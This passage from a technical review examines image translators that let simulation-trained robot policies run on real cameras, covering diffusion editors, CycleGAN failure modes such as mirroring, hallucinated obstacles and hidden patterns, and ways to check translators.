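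Errors also last longer with a twin. A translator that works on single frames processes each one independently, so a bad frame need not affect the next, but a block misplaced in the twin stays misplaced until the correction succeeds. The image rendered from the twin still looks normal, so the policy cannot tell from it that the block is in the wrong place.

### Simulation in the loop without demonstrations

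*SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which a robot arm routes a cable through U-shaped clips, using a policy trained entirely in simulation. The policy learned by reinforcement on a cable modeled as a chain of short rigid links. Its inputs are the arm's joint angles, the gripper's pose and the positions of four points on the cable just behind the gripper.

At deployment, the system estimates those four points from camera images and simulates only the arm and the clips, not the cable. At each step, it sets the simulated arm to the real arm's measured joint angles, applies the policy's action in the simulator, and sends the resulting joint angles to the real arm. The simulated arm therefore cannot drift away from the real one, as it can in real-is-sim. The simulator also stops the simulated arm at a clip, so the targets sent to the real arm avoid the clip.

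The robot routed the cable through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two in 22 of 24 and through three in 18 of 24. Ordinary motion planning handled the grasping and the movement between clips. In a separate one-clip test, the method succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. The team also tried sending the policy's actions straight to the real arm, after tuning the simulated controller to match the real one and penalizing collisions during training. That succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the collision penalty, it never succeeded.

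*MATTERIX* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for chemistry laboratories. A vision model estimates the objects' poses to set up the twin, and the real robot then receives the simulated robot's new state after each step. The real robot's controller lets the arm give way slightly on contact, which compensates for small mismatches.

SILO requires the clips' shapes and positions in advance, and the arm stops and starts as the simulation and the real scene synchronise. Tao and colleagues therefore limit the method to slow tasks in which little moves between commands.

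## Using general image generators to restore the training domain

Real-is-sim and SILO need someone to model the important objects in advance, and VR-Goggles needed about 2,000 photographs of each new place. A general image generator might need neither, because it was trained on a huge number of web pictures, including streets at night, in fog and under snow, and may already be able to turn a night street into a daytime one. Most of the evidence comes from recognition tests, in which a network labels what is in a picture. These tests have no closed loop, because a wrong label doesn't change the next image.

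### Adding noise and removing it

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a picture x₀:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and noise gradually replaces the picture. A network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

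The same network can also alter an existing picture. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used this to repair damaged photographs before a classifier labelled them. They trained the diffusion model on the same clean photographs as the classifier, then kept both fixed. Their method, DDA, handles each test picture in four steps:

1. The program adds a moderate amount of noise, which covers both the damage and the fine detail.
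2. The diffusion model removes the noise in small steps and fills in detail typical of clean photographs, the only kind it has learned from.
3. After each step, the program compares coarse versions of the original and of the expected result, and adjusts the picture to bring them closer. This guidance keeps the large shapes in place.
4. The classifier labels both the original and the repaired picture, and the program averages the two sets of probabilities.

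Adding too little noise leaves the damage visible, while adding too much erases the object, so the model may generate a different one. Guidance makes this trade-off easier. On noisy pictures, a standard classifier was right 48.7% of the time with guidance and 19.5% without it, before any averaging.

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and frost. At the most severe level, DDA raised the standard classifier's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7% and the strongest classifier's from 45.6% to 49.4%. On another set, with kinds of damage chosen to be unlike these, two newer classifiers did slightly worse with DDA.

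Fog and frost are hard to remove because they also change the coarse version of the picture, so guidance preserves them. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frosted photograph of a salamander, in which DDA strengthened the frost pattern until the classifier labelled the picture a spider web. SteeringTTA develops four candidate pictures and favours those that the classifier labels most confidently, but this raised average accuracy only from 31.1% to 31.6%. Even using the correct label to choose between candidates raised it to only 33.5%.

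Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Everything to the Synthetic* that the repaired pictures still differ from the classifier's training photographs, so they also adapted the classifier to diffusion-made pictures. This changes the downstream model, whereas DDA leaves it unchanged.

### Describing the training domain in words

DDA needs a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own domain, and Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, pointed out that work of this kind had mostly dealt with damage to individual pixels. Turning night into day is a much larger change. Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, use ready-made image editors for it, which take a picture and a written instruction:

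prediction = f(G(test image, description of the training domain))

Here f is the recognition network and G is the editor, both used without further training. The main editors were Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open model, and FLUX.1 Kontext Max, a commercial one.

The usual alternative is to generate training images for every condition the network might encounter. Engineers can't list all of those conditions, but they know what their training data looked like, so they can use one description of it for night, snow and any other condition.

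Short handwritten instructions to the image editor, such as "remove snow from the image", often failed. Jadon and colleagues instead had GPT-5, a language model, write the instruction from a detailed request that specified the recognition task, the editor, the kind of scene and the likely problems. For driving, the resulting instruction was to show the scene on a bright, dry, sunny day without changing any object or the camera angle.

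For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, they averaged the predictions for the original and edited pictures, much as DDA does. For object detection and classification, they used only the edited picture.

### Large gains at night and in bad weather

The street-scene networks in the table were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street photographs. The segmentation scores, averaged over five networks, measure how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detection scores combine how many objects the network finds with how many of its detections are right.

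| Test | Unedited | Edited by Qwen | Edited by FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, bad weather (ACDC) | 50.4 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| Segmentation, night (Dark Zurich) | 28.6 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Segmentation, night in other places (BDD100K-Night) | 29.7 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| Segmentation, mixed conditions in other places (BDD100K) | 51.8 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| Detection at night, Faster R-CNN | 13.4 | 18.4 | 28.4 |
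| Detection at night, Mask R-CNN | 10.2 | 19.0 | 31.8 |
| Classifying drawings and other renderings (ImageNet-R), ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 60.8% | – |

Weak networks gained the most. In bad weather, Qwen's edits added 16.3 points for the weakest segmentation network and 5.9 for the strongest. With edited images, the weakest network slightly outscored the second strongest with unedited ones.

On ImageNet-R, the best training method in the comparison reached 46.8%, compared with 60.8% with editing. Part of the gain probably comes from the editor, a much larger model, doing some of the classification, since it can hardly turn a rough sketch of a dog into a convincing photograph without in effect recognising the dog.

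The training domain was also unusually easy to describe. Sunny streets are common in web pictures and can be specified in a few words. A particular simulator's colours, textures and shadows are harder to put into words, and none of these tests translated images into a simulator's style.

### Missing pedestrians

Qwen's edits made detectors much worse at finding people, lowering the score for that class from 16.1 to 5.0 with Faster R-CNN and from 15.9 to 4.5 with Mask R-CNN, although the average over all classes rose. FLUX's edits more than doubled the score for people with both detectors. An engineer who looked only at the average would have approved Qwen despite its effect on pedestrian detection. Averaging each edited picture with the original might have limited the drop with Qwen, but the detectors received only the edited pictures.

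On BDD100K, Qwen's edits raised the scores of the three weaker segmentation networks and lowered those of the two stronger ones, the strongest by 3 points. A strong network can already segment many of these images, so the editor's mistakes may outweigh its corrections. Results also depend heavily on the editor. On BDD100K-Night, five editors raised the strongest network's score from 40.6 to between 42.3 and 49.1.

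A less careful request to GPT-5 produced an instruction that removed a car along with the snow. Even with a good instruction, the output varies. When Jadon and colleagues edited the Dark Zurich pictures ten times with the same instruction and different random numbers, each network's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points. This variation hardly matters for an average over separate photographs, but it could appear as flicker in the sequence of edited images a robot would receive.

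Jadon and colleagues argue that editing reduces aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from the image itself, because the editor has learned what scenes usually look like. This is true of a kerb half hidden by snow, whose course is easy to guess. But if the camera recorded no trace of a cyclist in the dark, the edited picture will probably show an empty road in full daylight, and the network may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

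### Too slow for most robots

DDA took 13.5 seconds per picture on a 2018 graphics card. A faster way of removing the noise cut this to 2.4 seconds but lowered the standard classifier's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

The newer editors are much larger. Jadon and colleagues measured 90.5 seconds per image for a large one. A small one took about 2 seconds on an A100 data-centre processor and 0.4 seconds on the newer B200. Other measurements are similar. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) reports 56 seconds for FLUX.1 Kontext with 28 denoising steps on a workstation card. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) reports about 1.5 seconds for a single pass through the main network of FLUX.2-klein on an A100.

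The navigation robot in the VR-Goggles experiments issued 13 commands a second, and Abou-Chakra and colleagues corrected their simulation 60 times a second. A control loop that runs 10 to 60 times a second has 17 to 100 milliseconds for each update, including the time the policy needs. The fastest edit takes 0.4 seconds, which is 4 to 24 times too long, and requires a processor that a small robot cannot carry. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds and more than a kilometre in 90.5 seconds.

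Running several processors in parallel would produce more images per second but would not make any single image arrive sooner. The delay matters less for a robot arm that plans several movements at a time and can pause between them.

### Smaller diffusion models in control loops

The closest control experiments use smaller diffusion models adapted to a particular simulator. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak et al., 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five to ten pictures from a driving simulator to link a made-up word to the simulator's style. At deployment, the model receives the camera frame, an instruction containing that word, and one simulator picture as a style example. This avoids having to describe the simulator in ordinary language.

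The driving policies learned by imitation in simulation and stayed fixed. The team deliberately made the real settings different from the training ones. A small car trained on a neat simulated track drove on a track made of black tissue laid over a creased green tablecloth. A larger vehicle trained on a dirt road drove on pavements outdoors. Without translation, both often left the path.

Each method had ten runs per vehicle. The small car succeeded in nine with diffusion, nine with CycleGAN and eight with domain randomisation. On straight paths, the larger vehicle succeeded in nine, seven and six, respectively. Differences this small could be due to chance. The savings in data and training time are clearer. Diffusion needed ten images and about 12 minutes of training, while CycleGAN needed thousands of images and 8 to 14 hours. The reported reduction of over 40% in the visual gap measures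 the similarity of image styles, not driving performance.

The speed Samak and colleagues report, 5 to 7 "IPS" on the vehicles' computers, is hard to interpret because they define IPS as denoising iterations per second but also compare it to a frequency in hertz. If each frame took five iterations, the small car would receive only about 1.4 translated frames a second. They describe the system as suitable for slow vehicles. More iterations did not always improve the image, since 30 steps with a related model added basketball players to the scene.

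Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *D3P*, used a diffusion model to translate camera images for a policy that controls a robot arm fitting a square nut over a peg. They trained the translator on paired simulator images, as in RCAN. The arm completed the task in a demonstration, but the paper gives no real-world success rate. It reports a control rate of 33.68 Hz on a desktop computer with an older graphics card, but no separate time for the translator. In simulation, the policy for this task planned four movements at a time. If the policy did the same on the real arm, it needed a new image only about eight times a second.

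A GAN may still be the better choice when speed matters, because it produces an image in one pass. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) notes that GANs match the best diffusion methods at translating images. It suggests that a diffusion model's ability to produce varied outputs may be a disadvantage here, because the camera frame fixes the content and the simulator fixes the style.

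Image generators that produce better-looking edits would not necessarily make better translators. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) tested editors that draw the result a robot should achieve, such as a cup in its new position. Standard measures of editing quality ranked the top methods in the wrong order for robot success. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* (2026) studied translators that make simulated ultrasound images look real during training. It found that neither realistic single frames nor a policy's success in the simulator was enough to show that the policy would work on the real robot. It concludes that engineers also have to check how the features that matter for the task change over time.

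## What the method assumes, and how translators fail

A translated image can look exactly like the simulator's output and still show the wrong scene. To define a correct translation, let s be the part of the world's state that matters for the task, such as the positions of the robot and the obstacles. Let n be the nuisance, which is everything else that affects a photograph, such as lighting, shadows and the colour of the carpet. The simulator draws the image f(s), the real camera records h(s, n), and π is the policy.

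### Four assumptions

The policy behaves on the real robot as it does in simulation if four conditions hold:

1. The translator produces the right picture, G(h(s, n)) ≈ f(s), whatever the nuisance.
2. Actions have the same effect in both worlds. If T(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, then T is the same for the simulator and the robot.
3. The policy has trained on states like those the robot meets.
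4. The state hardly changes between the moment the camera takes a picture and the moment the robot acts on it.

A better translator can make camera images look more like the simulator's, but it can't correct differences between how the simulated and real robots move, as navigation tests by Truong and colleagues showed. Translation also adds to the delay. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 4 cm in the 77 milliseconds that VR-Goggles took for each command.

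Gaps in the simulator affect the translator as well as the policy. If the simulator has no dogs, it can't produce a correct match for a real image of a street with a dog. Adversarial training rewards the translator G for outputs that look like the simulator's, so G may turn the dog into a bush or leave it out.

### From image errors to crashes

Suppose that the translated picture is never further than e from the correct one, and that changing the image by one unit changes the policy's action by at most L units:

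‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

With the translated picture as x and the correct one as x′, this becomes

‖π(G(h(s, n))) − π(f(s))‖ ≤ L e

If L is 0.2 degrees of steering per unit and e is 5 units, the steering is off by at most 1 degree.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. A policy that brakes for a distant pedestrian has to change its action sharply when a few dozen pixels change, so its L is large. A policy that chooses between separate actions, such as turning 30 degrees left or right, has no finite L, because the slightest change in the image can reverse the turn when the policy is near the point where its choice flips. The guarantee also depends on e, the largest error over all frames, but tests of translators usually report an average.

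In closed loop, each wrong action also changes the states that follow. Assume that an action error of one unit shifts the next state by at most B units. Assume too that when the policy runs in simulation, one step makes two nearby states at most ρ times as far apart as they were. Now compare the real robot with an imaginary one that receives perfect translations, and let d_k be the distance between them after k steps. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most ρ and adds at most B L e:

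d_{k+1} ≤ ρ d_k + B L e

If both robots start in the same state, then

d_k ≤ B L e (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^{k−1})

Suppose B L e is 1 mm. With ρ = 0.9, the policy steers back towards its intended path, and the distance stays below 1 cm. After 100 steps, the distance can reach 10 cm with ρ = 1 and 2.6 metres with ρ = 1.05.

These are worst cases, and random errors would partly cancel out. But translation errors are often systematic, since the same shadow can cause the same mistake in frame after frame. The calculation also treats e as fixed, but translations may get worse if the robot drifts into places missing from the translator's training images.

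### What the camera did not record

Two different states, s₁ and s₂, can give the same camera image y. At night, an empty lane and a lane with a dark branch lying across it may look equally black. The correct simulated pictures differ by some distance D, but the translator produces only one picture for y, so

‖G(y) − f(s₁)‖ + ‖G(y) − f(s₂)‖ ≥ D

G is therefore wrong by at least D/2 in one of the two cases, and no amount of training can change that.

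Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out the consequences for networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, such as those of an MRI scanner. For each measurement, the counterpart of D is the largest distance between two realistic images that could have produced it. They prove that a network will add small false details if its output barely changes with measurement noise, or if it produces only a narrow range of images when the measurement allows a wide range. They also prove an upper limit on the size of the false details for networks whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the measurement.

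Such details can be hard to notice. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of an AI method for faster MRI scans in which 94.5% of the image sequences were of good or fair quality, but 84.8% contained new artefacts.

A robot can recover the missing information only from another source, such as a second sensor or the earlier frames that real-is-sim builds into its running simulation.

### A mirrored world that passes the tests

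Even when the camera records everything that matters, unpaired training may not find the right G. For example, CycleGAN's losses permit a translator that swaps left and right bends if the reverse translator swaps them back.

Consider a robot in corridors where left and right turns are equally common and every view is as likely as its mirror image. Let G* and F* be a perfect pair of translators, and let m mirror an image, so that mirroring twice restores the original. Now define a second pair:

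G′(y) = m(G*(y))

F′(x) = F*(m(x))

The outputs of G′ are mirrored simulator images. These are exactly as common as the originals, so the discriminator has nothing to detect, and the same goes for F′. The round trip works too:

F′(G′(y)) = F*(m(m(G*(y)))) = F*(G*(y)) = y

The mirrored pair therefore has adversarial and cycle losses as low as those of the perfect pair. But when the corridor bends left and the correct steering is −0.3, the policy receives an image of a right bend and steers +0.3, into the wall.

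Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved more generally that any rearrangement of a domain's images that leaves their probabilities unchanged, as mirroring does here, turns one perfect solution of CycleGAN's losses into another. Any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. Under mild conditions these rearrangements exist, and some are smooth enough for a neural network to learn.

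In one experiment, a CycleGAN was trained to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. It learned to swap digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, even though the obvious solution was to leave every image unchanged.

Moriakov and colleagues also tested mirroring directly. They trained a CycleGAN to translate between two types of brain scan, then flipped its outputs left to right. Because brains are nearly symmetrical, the training loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, while the squared error against the correct scan rose about sevenfold. The network had not learned to flip images itself, but the training loss would have done little to prevent it.

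Adding a loss that penalises any difference between an image and its translation raised the total loss for the flip from 0.46 to 2.31. However, this loss needs a small weight when the two kinds of image look very different, and a small weight may not prevent wrong solutions.

Mirroring a whole scene is probably rare in practice. The digit translator had a layer that mixed information from the whole image, which makes sweeping changes easy. Many translators build each output pixel mainly from nearby input pixels, so they could not easily mirror a scene. The shift loss in VR-Goggles would also penalize mirroring, because moving the photograph to the right would move the mirrored picture to the left. Neither the reliance on nearby pixels nor the shift loss would prevent a translator from swapping objects in place, such as drawing chairs as bins and bins as chairs.

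### Invented and erased obstacles

The correct translator is one of the best solutions in the mirror example, but it may not be if the real and simulated training images contain different things.

Suppose that 10% of real frames and 50% of simulated frames contain an obstacle. For the translated frames to match the simulated distribution exactly, 50 in every 100 must contain an obstacle. At most 10 of those obstacles can be real, so the translator G must add one to at least 40 of the 90 empty frames (44%). A robot using this translator would repeatedly brake for obstacles that aren't there.

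The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If half of the real frames but only 10% of the simulated ones contain an obstacle, G must erase the obstacle from at least 40 of every 50 real frames that contain one to match the simulated distribution exactly. In general, when a share p of the real frames and a share q of the simulated ones contain some object, exact matching forces an error in at least |q − p| of all translated frames.

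Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, varied this mismatch deliberately while translating one type of brain scan into another. Half of the input scans showed a tumour, and the share of target scans with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% across eleven levels. They trained three models at each level, 33 in all: a CycleGAN, a GAN whose discriminator also received the input scan, and a network with only a pixel-by-pixel loss. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 new scans.

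As the share of target scans with tumours rose, so did the share of CycleGAN's translations that were diagnosed with a tumour. CycleGAN removed tumours when trained only on healthy target scans and added them to healthy brains when trained only on target scans with tumours. Training with the pixel loss gave the most consistent results and failed badly only when the training data contained no tumours.

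The comparison somewhat favours the pixel loss, because the two methods other than CycleGAN need paired scans and so always had the same share of tumours on both sides. The classifier was also only 80% accurate. Still, the trend with CycleGAN matches the arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret such translations directly, and the same concern applies to a policy that acts on translated images.

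Driving images have a similar problem. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) examines translators that turn daytime street photographs into night ones to train object detectors. Night photographs are full of small lights, so a discriminator that judges overall style rewards a translator for adding them, and false tail lights and traffic signals appear in the background. A detector trained only on daytime photographs scored 8.3 for traffic lights at night. Adding images from any of ten earlier translators lowered the score to between 3.5 and 6.5.

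The solution adds a second discriminator output that marks every pixel that looks like a car, a traffic light or another labelled object. If the daytime labels record only background at a marked pixel, one loss penalises the translator and another pushes the features there away from those typical of the object. The traffic-light score rose to 8.6, only slightly above the score without any translated images. The average over all classes rose from 13.8 to 17.4, compared with 17.9 from training on real night photographs.

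The method needs labelled objects in its input images, so for real-to-sim translation someone would have to label the photographs from the robot's camera. An easier precaution is to train the translator on simulated images that contain obstacles about as often as the real ones do. The policy can still train on a different mix of scenes with many more obstacles.

### Labels and pairs that restore a unique solution

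Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, looked for conditions under which only the correct translator satisfies the losses. They divided both image collections into labelled groups and gave each group its own discriminator. In the corridor example, the groups could be left bends and right bends. A translator that mirrors images would then produce right bends in the left-bend group, and that group's discriminator would detect them. Separate groups for frames with and without obstacles would also keep the losses from rewarding invented obstacles.

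The groups have to be different enough. For any two separate regions of the space of possible images, at least one group must fall into them with different probabilities. If a given pair of groups fails this test with a probability of at most c, then with I groups the correct translator is the only solution with a probability of at least

1 − c^{I(I−1)/2}

For c = 0.5, this is 50% with two groups and 98% with four. If the condition fails only within small regions, the translation error stays small in proportion to their size.

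Shrestha and Fu tested the method on digits that the translator had to rotate by 90 degrees. Their method's images were closer to the correct ones than CycleGAN's, scoring 0.11 against 0.27 on a measure of perceived difference. In a task that turned outlines into photographs of rotated shoes, the scores were 0.29 and 0.65. The groups were simple, such as boots and sandals. For a third task, with faces, an image-recognition model supplied the labels automatically. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends the approach to flow matching, a way of training generators that is related to diffusion.

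A few image pairs can replace the labels. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that a single correct pair is enough to rule out all the wrong solutions if each input pixel influences only a few output pixels. A translator that mirrors the image also meets this condition, but one photograph of a left bend paired with its simulated copy would rule it out.

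On the rotated digits, training with one pair gave an error of 0.20, versus 0.60 for CycleGAN. The shoes needed ten pairs, because real images meet the assumption only roughly and training does not find the exact optimum. Ten is still far fewer than the thousands of pairs engineers collected for touch sensors, so rebuilding ten real scenes in the simulator may be worth the effort.

Neither theorem fully covers a robot's translator, because both assume that real and simulated images correspond one to one. In real-to-sim translation, photographs of the same corridor at noon and at dusk should give the same simulated image, so many real images share one counterpart. Shrestha and colleagues also assume exact pairs and unlimited data.

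### Content hidden in faint patterns

If many real images translate to the same simulated image, recovering the original from it should be impossible, because the simulated image does not record whether it was noon or dusk. CycleGAN can still recover the original because it encodes the missing information imperceptibly in the simulated image.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, discovered this with aerial photographs and street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The roof looked plain grey in the translated map, yet the second translator reproduced the dots exactly when it turned the map back into a photograph. Raising the contrast revealed a fine pattern in the grey area that had been invisible to the eye.

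Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the pattern enough to ruin the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression. Noise that varied slowly across the image did little damage, so most of the pattern's information was in the finest detail.

This weakens the protection the cycle loss gives a robot. If G removes a chair from the visible picture but encodes it in a faint pattern, F can restore the chair and the loss stays low, while the policy receives what looks like an empty floor. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019), for example, a CycleGAN that translated driving-game frames into maps of labelled regions marked a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

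They tested two defences during training. One adds random noise Δ to the translated image before the return trip, which drowns out the hidden pattern:

L_noisy = ‖F(G(y) + Δ) − y‖₁

The other adds a discriminator that receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and must tell which is the reconstruction. Because this discriminator compares two versions of the same scene, it can detect traces of hidden information more easily than one that compares unrelated images.

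Bashkirova and colleagues measured hiding by checking how much worse the reconstruction became when they rounded every colour in the translated map to the nearest one that real maps use. This rounding wipes out faint patterns. On the driving game, the error rose by 27.4 for plain CycleGAN, 9.2 with added noise and 11.4 with the second discriminator.

The translations improved much less. The average share of correctly labelled pixels per class rose from 22.6% to about 24% with either defence, while pix2pix, trained on paired images, reached 40.4%. Preventing the network from hiding information evidently does not train it to identify objects correctly. Chu and colleagues proposed another defence, an extra image channel in which the network could store the information openly, but left it for future work.

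### Deliberate tampering

The same sensitivity to faint patterns could help an attacker. Chu and colleagues made invisible changes to arbitrary maps so that the translator produced an aerial photograph of their choice. The changes needed shrank as training continued, because the cycle loss had made the translator more sensitive to such patterns.

The network they attacked turned simple images into detailed ones. A robot's translator does the opposite, turning detailed photographs into simple simulator images, so their experiment does not show that the robot's translator is equally easy to deceive. But other translators are vulnerable too. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (2020) describes small changes to photographs that disrupt face-editing networks, and cites earlier attacks on CycleGAN and a relative of pix2pix using traffic scenes.

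Placing an object in front of the camera is a more realistic attack than changing individual pixels, which requires access to the robot's camera feed. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) misled camera-based policies on real robots with textures designed in simulation and printed on cubes and cylinders. The attack worked slightly less well than in simulation because of lighting, shadows and print quality. Those policies had no translator. A translator might remove such a texture by repainting the object in plain colours, or it might give the attacker a second network to exploit.

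### Checking a translator before and during use

A monitor that receives only the translated images is unlikely to detect these errors. G is trained to produce images that look like ordinary simulator images, and a corridor with an invented obstacle fits that description. The policy's uncertainty, which Tai and colleagues used to choose between translations, has the same limitation.

A monitor should therefore receive the camera image as well. *HalluGen* (2025) tested a detector that estimates, from a degraded image and its restored version, whether the restoration contains invented content. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faulty image as more likely to contain invented content than a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.91 when the invented content contradicted the input, 0.77 when the two were compatible, and 0.73 on the outputs of real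 restoration networks.

A score of 0.73 is too low to justify stopping the robot at every alarm. At 13 frames a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would stop it about once every eight seconds.

A robot could check a translation by running the second translator and comparing its reconstruction with the camera image, but hidden patterns can let a wrong translation pass. Rounding the translated image's colours before reconstructing would remove most of the hidden information, though this suits only simulators that draw in a small number of flat colours. Bashkirova and colleagues used rounding to evaluate translators on stored images, not to monitor a robot.

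Another option is to generate several translations of the same frame and measure how much they differ. Iagaru and colleagues warn that the differences can be misleadingly small if the generator produces realistic pictures of things that do not occur. They instead estimate the smallest error that any network could achieve for a given input, and tested this on MRI scans, satellite images and digits. Their method requires a mathematical model of how the scene produces the measurement, which is hard to write down for a photograph of a cluttered room.

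Before deployment, engineers can compare translators by how well a policy drives with them. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such a test for a miniature car, though with translation in the opposite direction. A policy trained on real images drove in a simulated copy of the track while a translator made the simulated images look real. With the best of three translators, the car's average distance from the route was 13.1 cm, down from 28.0 cm. That translator, a network trained on 2,559 image pairs with only a pixel loss, beat pix2pix and another GAN. The pixel loss also did better on Cohen's brain scans.

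The failures above suggest two easier checks, though these are inferred rather than drawn from published tests. Engineers can add faint noise to the translated images and see whether the policy's actions change, which would reveal that it depends on hidden patterns. They can also train the translator twice from different random starting weights. If the two versions produce different pictures of the same corridor, at least one is wrong, although two that agree could share the same error.

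None of these checks helps when the obstacle does not appear in the camera image. A separate safeguard, such as the distance sensors on Blumenkamp and colleagues' navigation robot, can still work.

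## What the cases share, and how they compare with changing the training

Building and checking a translator takes work, so engineers have to weigh it against changing the training. The table compares the eight systems, with dashes marking missing speeds.

| Case | What goes in and comes out | Real data for the translator | Image pairs | Policy unchanged? | Speed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
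| VR-Goggles | Camera image to simulator-style image | About 2,000 images per place | None | Yes | 13 commands a second | Simulated rain and real robots |
| RCAN | Camera image to plain canonical image | None | Simulated pairs | No, it trained on the translator's output and also received the camera image | – | Real arms |
| BDA | Noisy colour and depth images to clean ones | 5,000 robot steps, from a noisy simulator in place of a robot | None | No, it trained further with corrected motion | – | Simulator only |
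| Church's fingertip sensor | Picture of markers to contact depth | 5,000 images per translator | Real and simulated | Yes | – | Real arm |
| Blumenkamp's navigation cameras | Fisheye image to 32 features | 80,000 images from eight layouts | Real and simulated | Partly, with a new encoder and the old head | – | Real robot |
| Camera depth models | Colour image and raw depth to clean depth | Over 17,000 images per camera | Simulated depth with imitated errors | Yes | Six images a second | Real arm |
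| Real-is-sim | Camera images to the state of a running simulation | A model of each object, built beforehand | None | Yes, but the main policies learned with the real robot attached | 60 updates a second | Real arm |
| Jadon's image editors | Photograph to one in the training conditions | None beyond the editor's own training | None | Yes, but it was a recognition network | 0.4 to 90 seconds an image | Recorded images |

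A simulation-trained policy ran unchanged on a real machine only with VR-Goggles, the fingertip sensor and the camera depth models, and in one real-is-sim experiment. In the other cases, the researchers trained the policy on the translator's output, trained it further, replaced its encoder, or had no policy at all.

Translators also trade off the local data they need against the time they take per frame. A small network fitted to one place or sensor can keep up with a slow robot, but someone has to record images from that place or sensor. A general image editor needs no local images, but is far slower. Real-is-sim is fast and needs little data because a person models the objects beforehand.

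The fingertip sensor, the depth models and real-is-sim all output physical quantities, such as distances and positions. In the touch and depth experiments, the real robot came fairly close to its simulated performance on most tasks. But these tasks differ too much from those in the other cases to attribute this result to the output format alone.

Few experiments have compared a deployment translator with a training-time method on the same real task. RCAN clearly outperformed domain randomisation at grasping, but Samak's diffusion translator did not clearly outperform domain randomisation on small vehicles. Yang's touch translator, used with an unchanged policy, only matched policies trained on simulated touch images. The strongest direct evidence for translation is therefore the RCAN experiment from 2018, and training methods have improved since then.

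### Recent policies that run without a translator

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made domain randomisation more selective. Their method, XFD, trains a policy to drive a small robot car around Duckietown, a model road system, and varies each simulated image least in the places that matter most for steering.

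XFD starts with a teacher, a policy that has already trained with ordinary domain randomisation. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel influenced the teacher's wheel commands, which gives a relevance map R with values from 0 to 1. A Fourier transform then splits the image into waves of different widths. The strength of each wave, its amplitude A, mostly affects contrast, texture and colour, while its phase mostly determines where edges fall. XFD changes only the amplitude:

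A′ = A (1 + ηΔ)

Δ is a bounded disturbance, and η is its strength, which rises during training. Reversing the transform gives an altered image I′, which the program blends with the original image I:

final image = I + (1 − R)(I′ − I)

A pixel with a brightness of 100 in the original image and 140 in the altered one ends up at 110 where R is 0.75 and at 140 where R is 0. Lane markings stay much as they were while the background changes. A new student policy learns from these images through reinforcement learning. Extra losses keep its actions and relevance map close to the teacher's.

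On a real track without obstacles, the student drove an average distance of 10.26 (the paper gives no unit), compared with 4.06 for the teacher and 1.37 for a policy trained without randomisation. The pattern was the same on a second track and with obstacles on either track, where the student's averages were all above 9.6 and the teacher's all below 3. Each average comes from ten runs. The student needs no extra computation at deployment and ran on a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer.

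This comparison is direct, but it covers only training methods, with one trained policy for each. Yao and colleagues did not test the Fourier step and the teacher losses separately. They also tuned the teacher's randomisation for performance in simulation, which may have favoured mild variation and left the teacher weak on real tracks.

*SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) relied on the scale and variety of its simulated data. Its policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and controls a two-armed robot on wheels in kitchen tasks such as putting a mug in the sink. The policy learned from about 200,000 simulated demonstrations in 100 generated houses, with random materials, lighting, camera positions and friction. It also learned to answer a million automatically generated questions, such as where objects are. Finally, it trained on recordings of its own attempts in other simulated homes.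 These recordings include the missed grasps and poor positions that scripted demonstrations lack.

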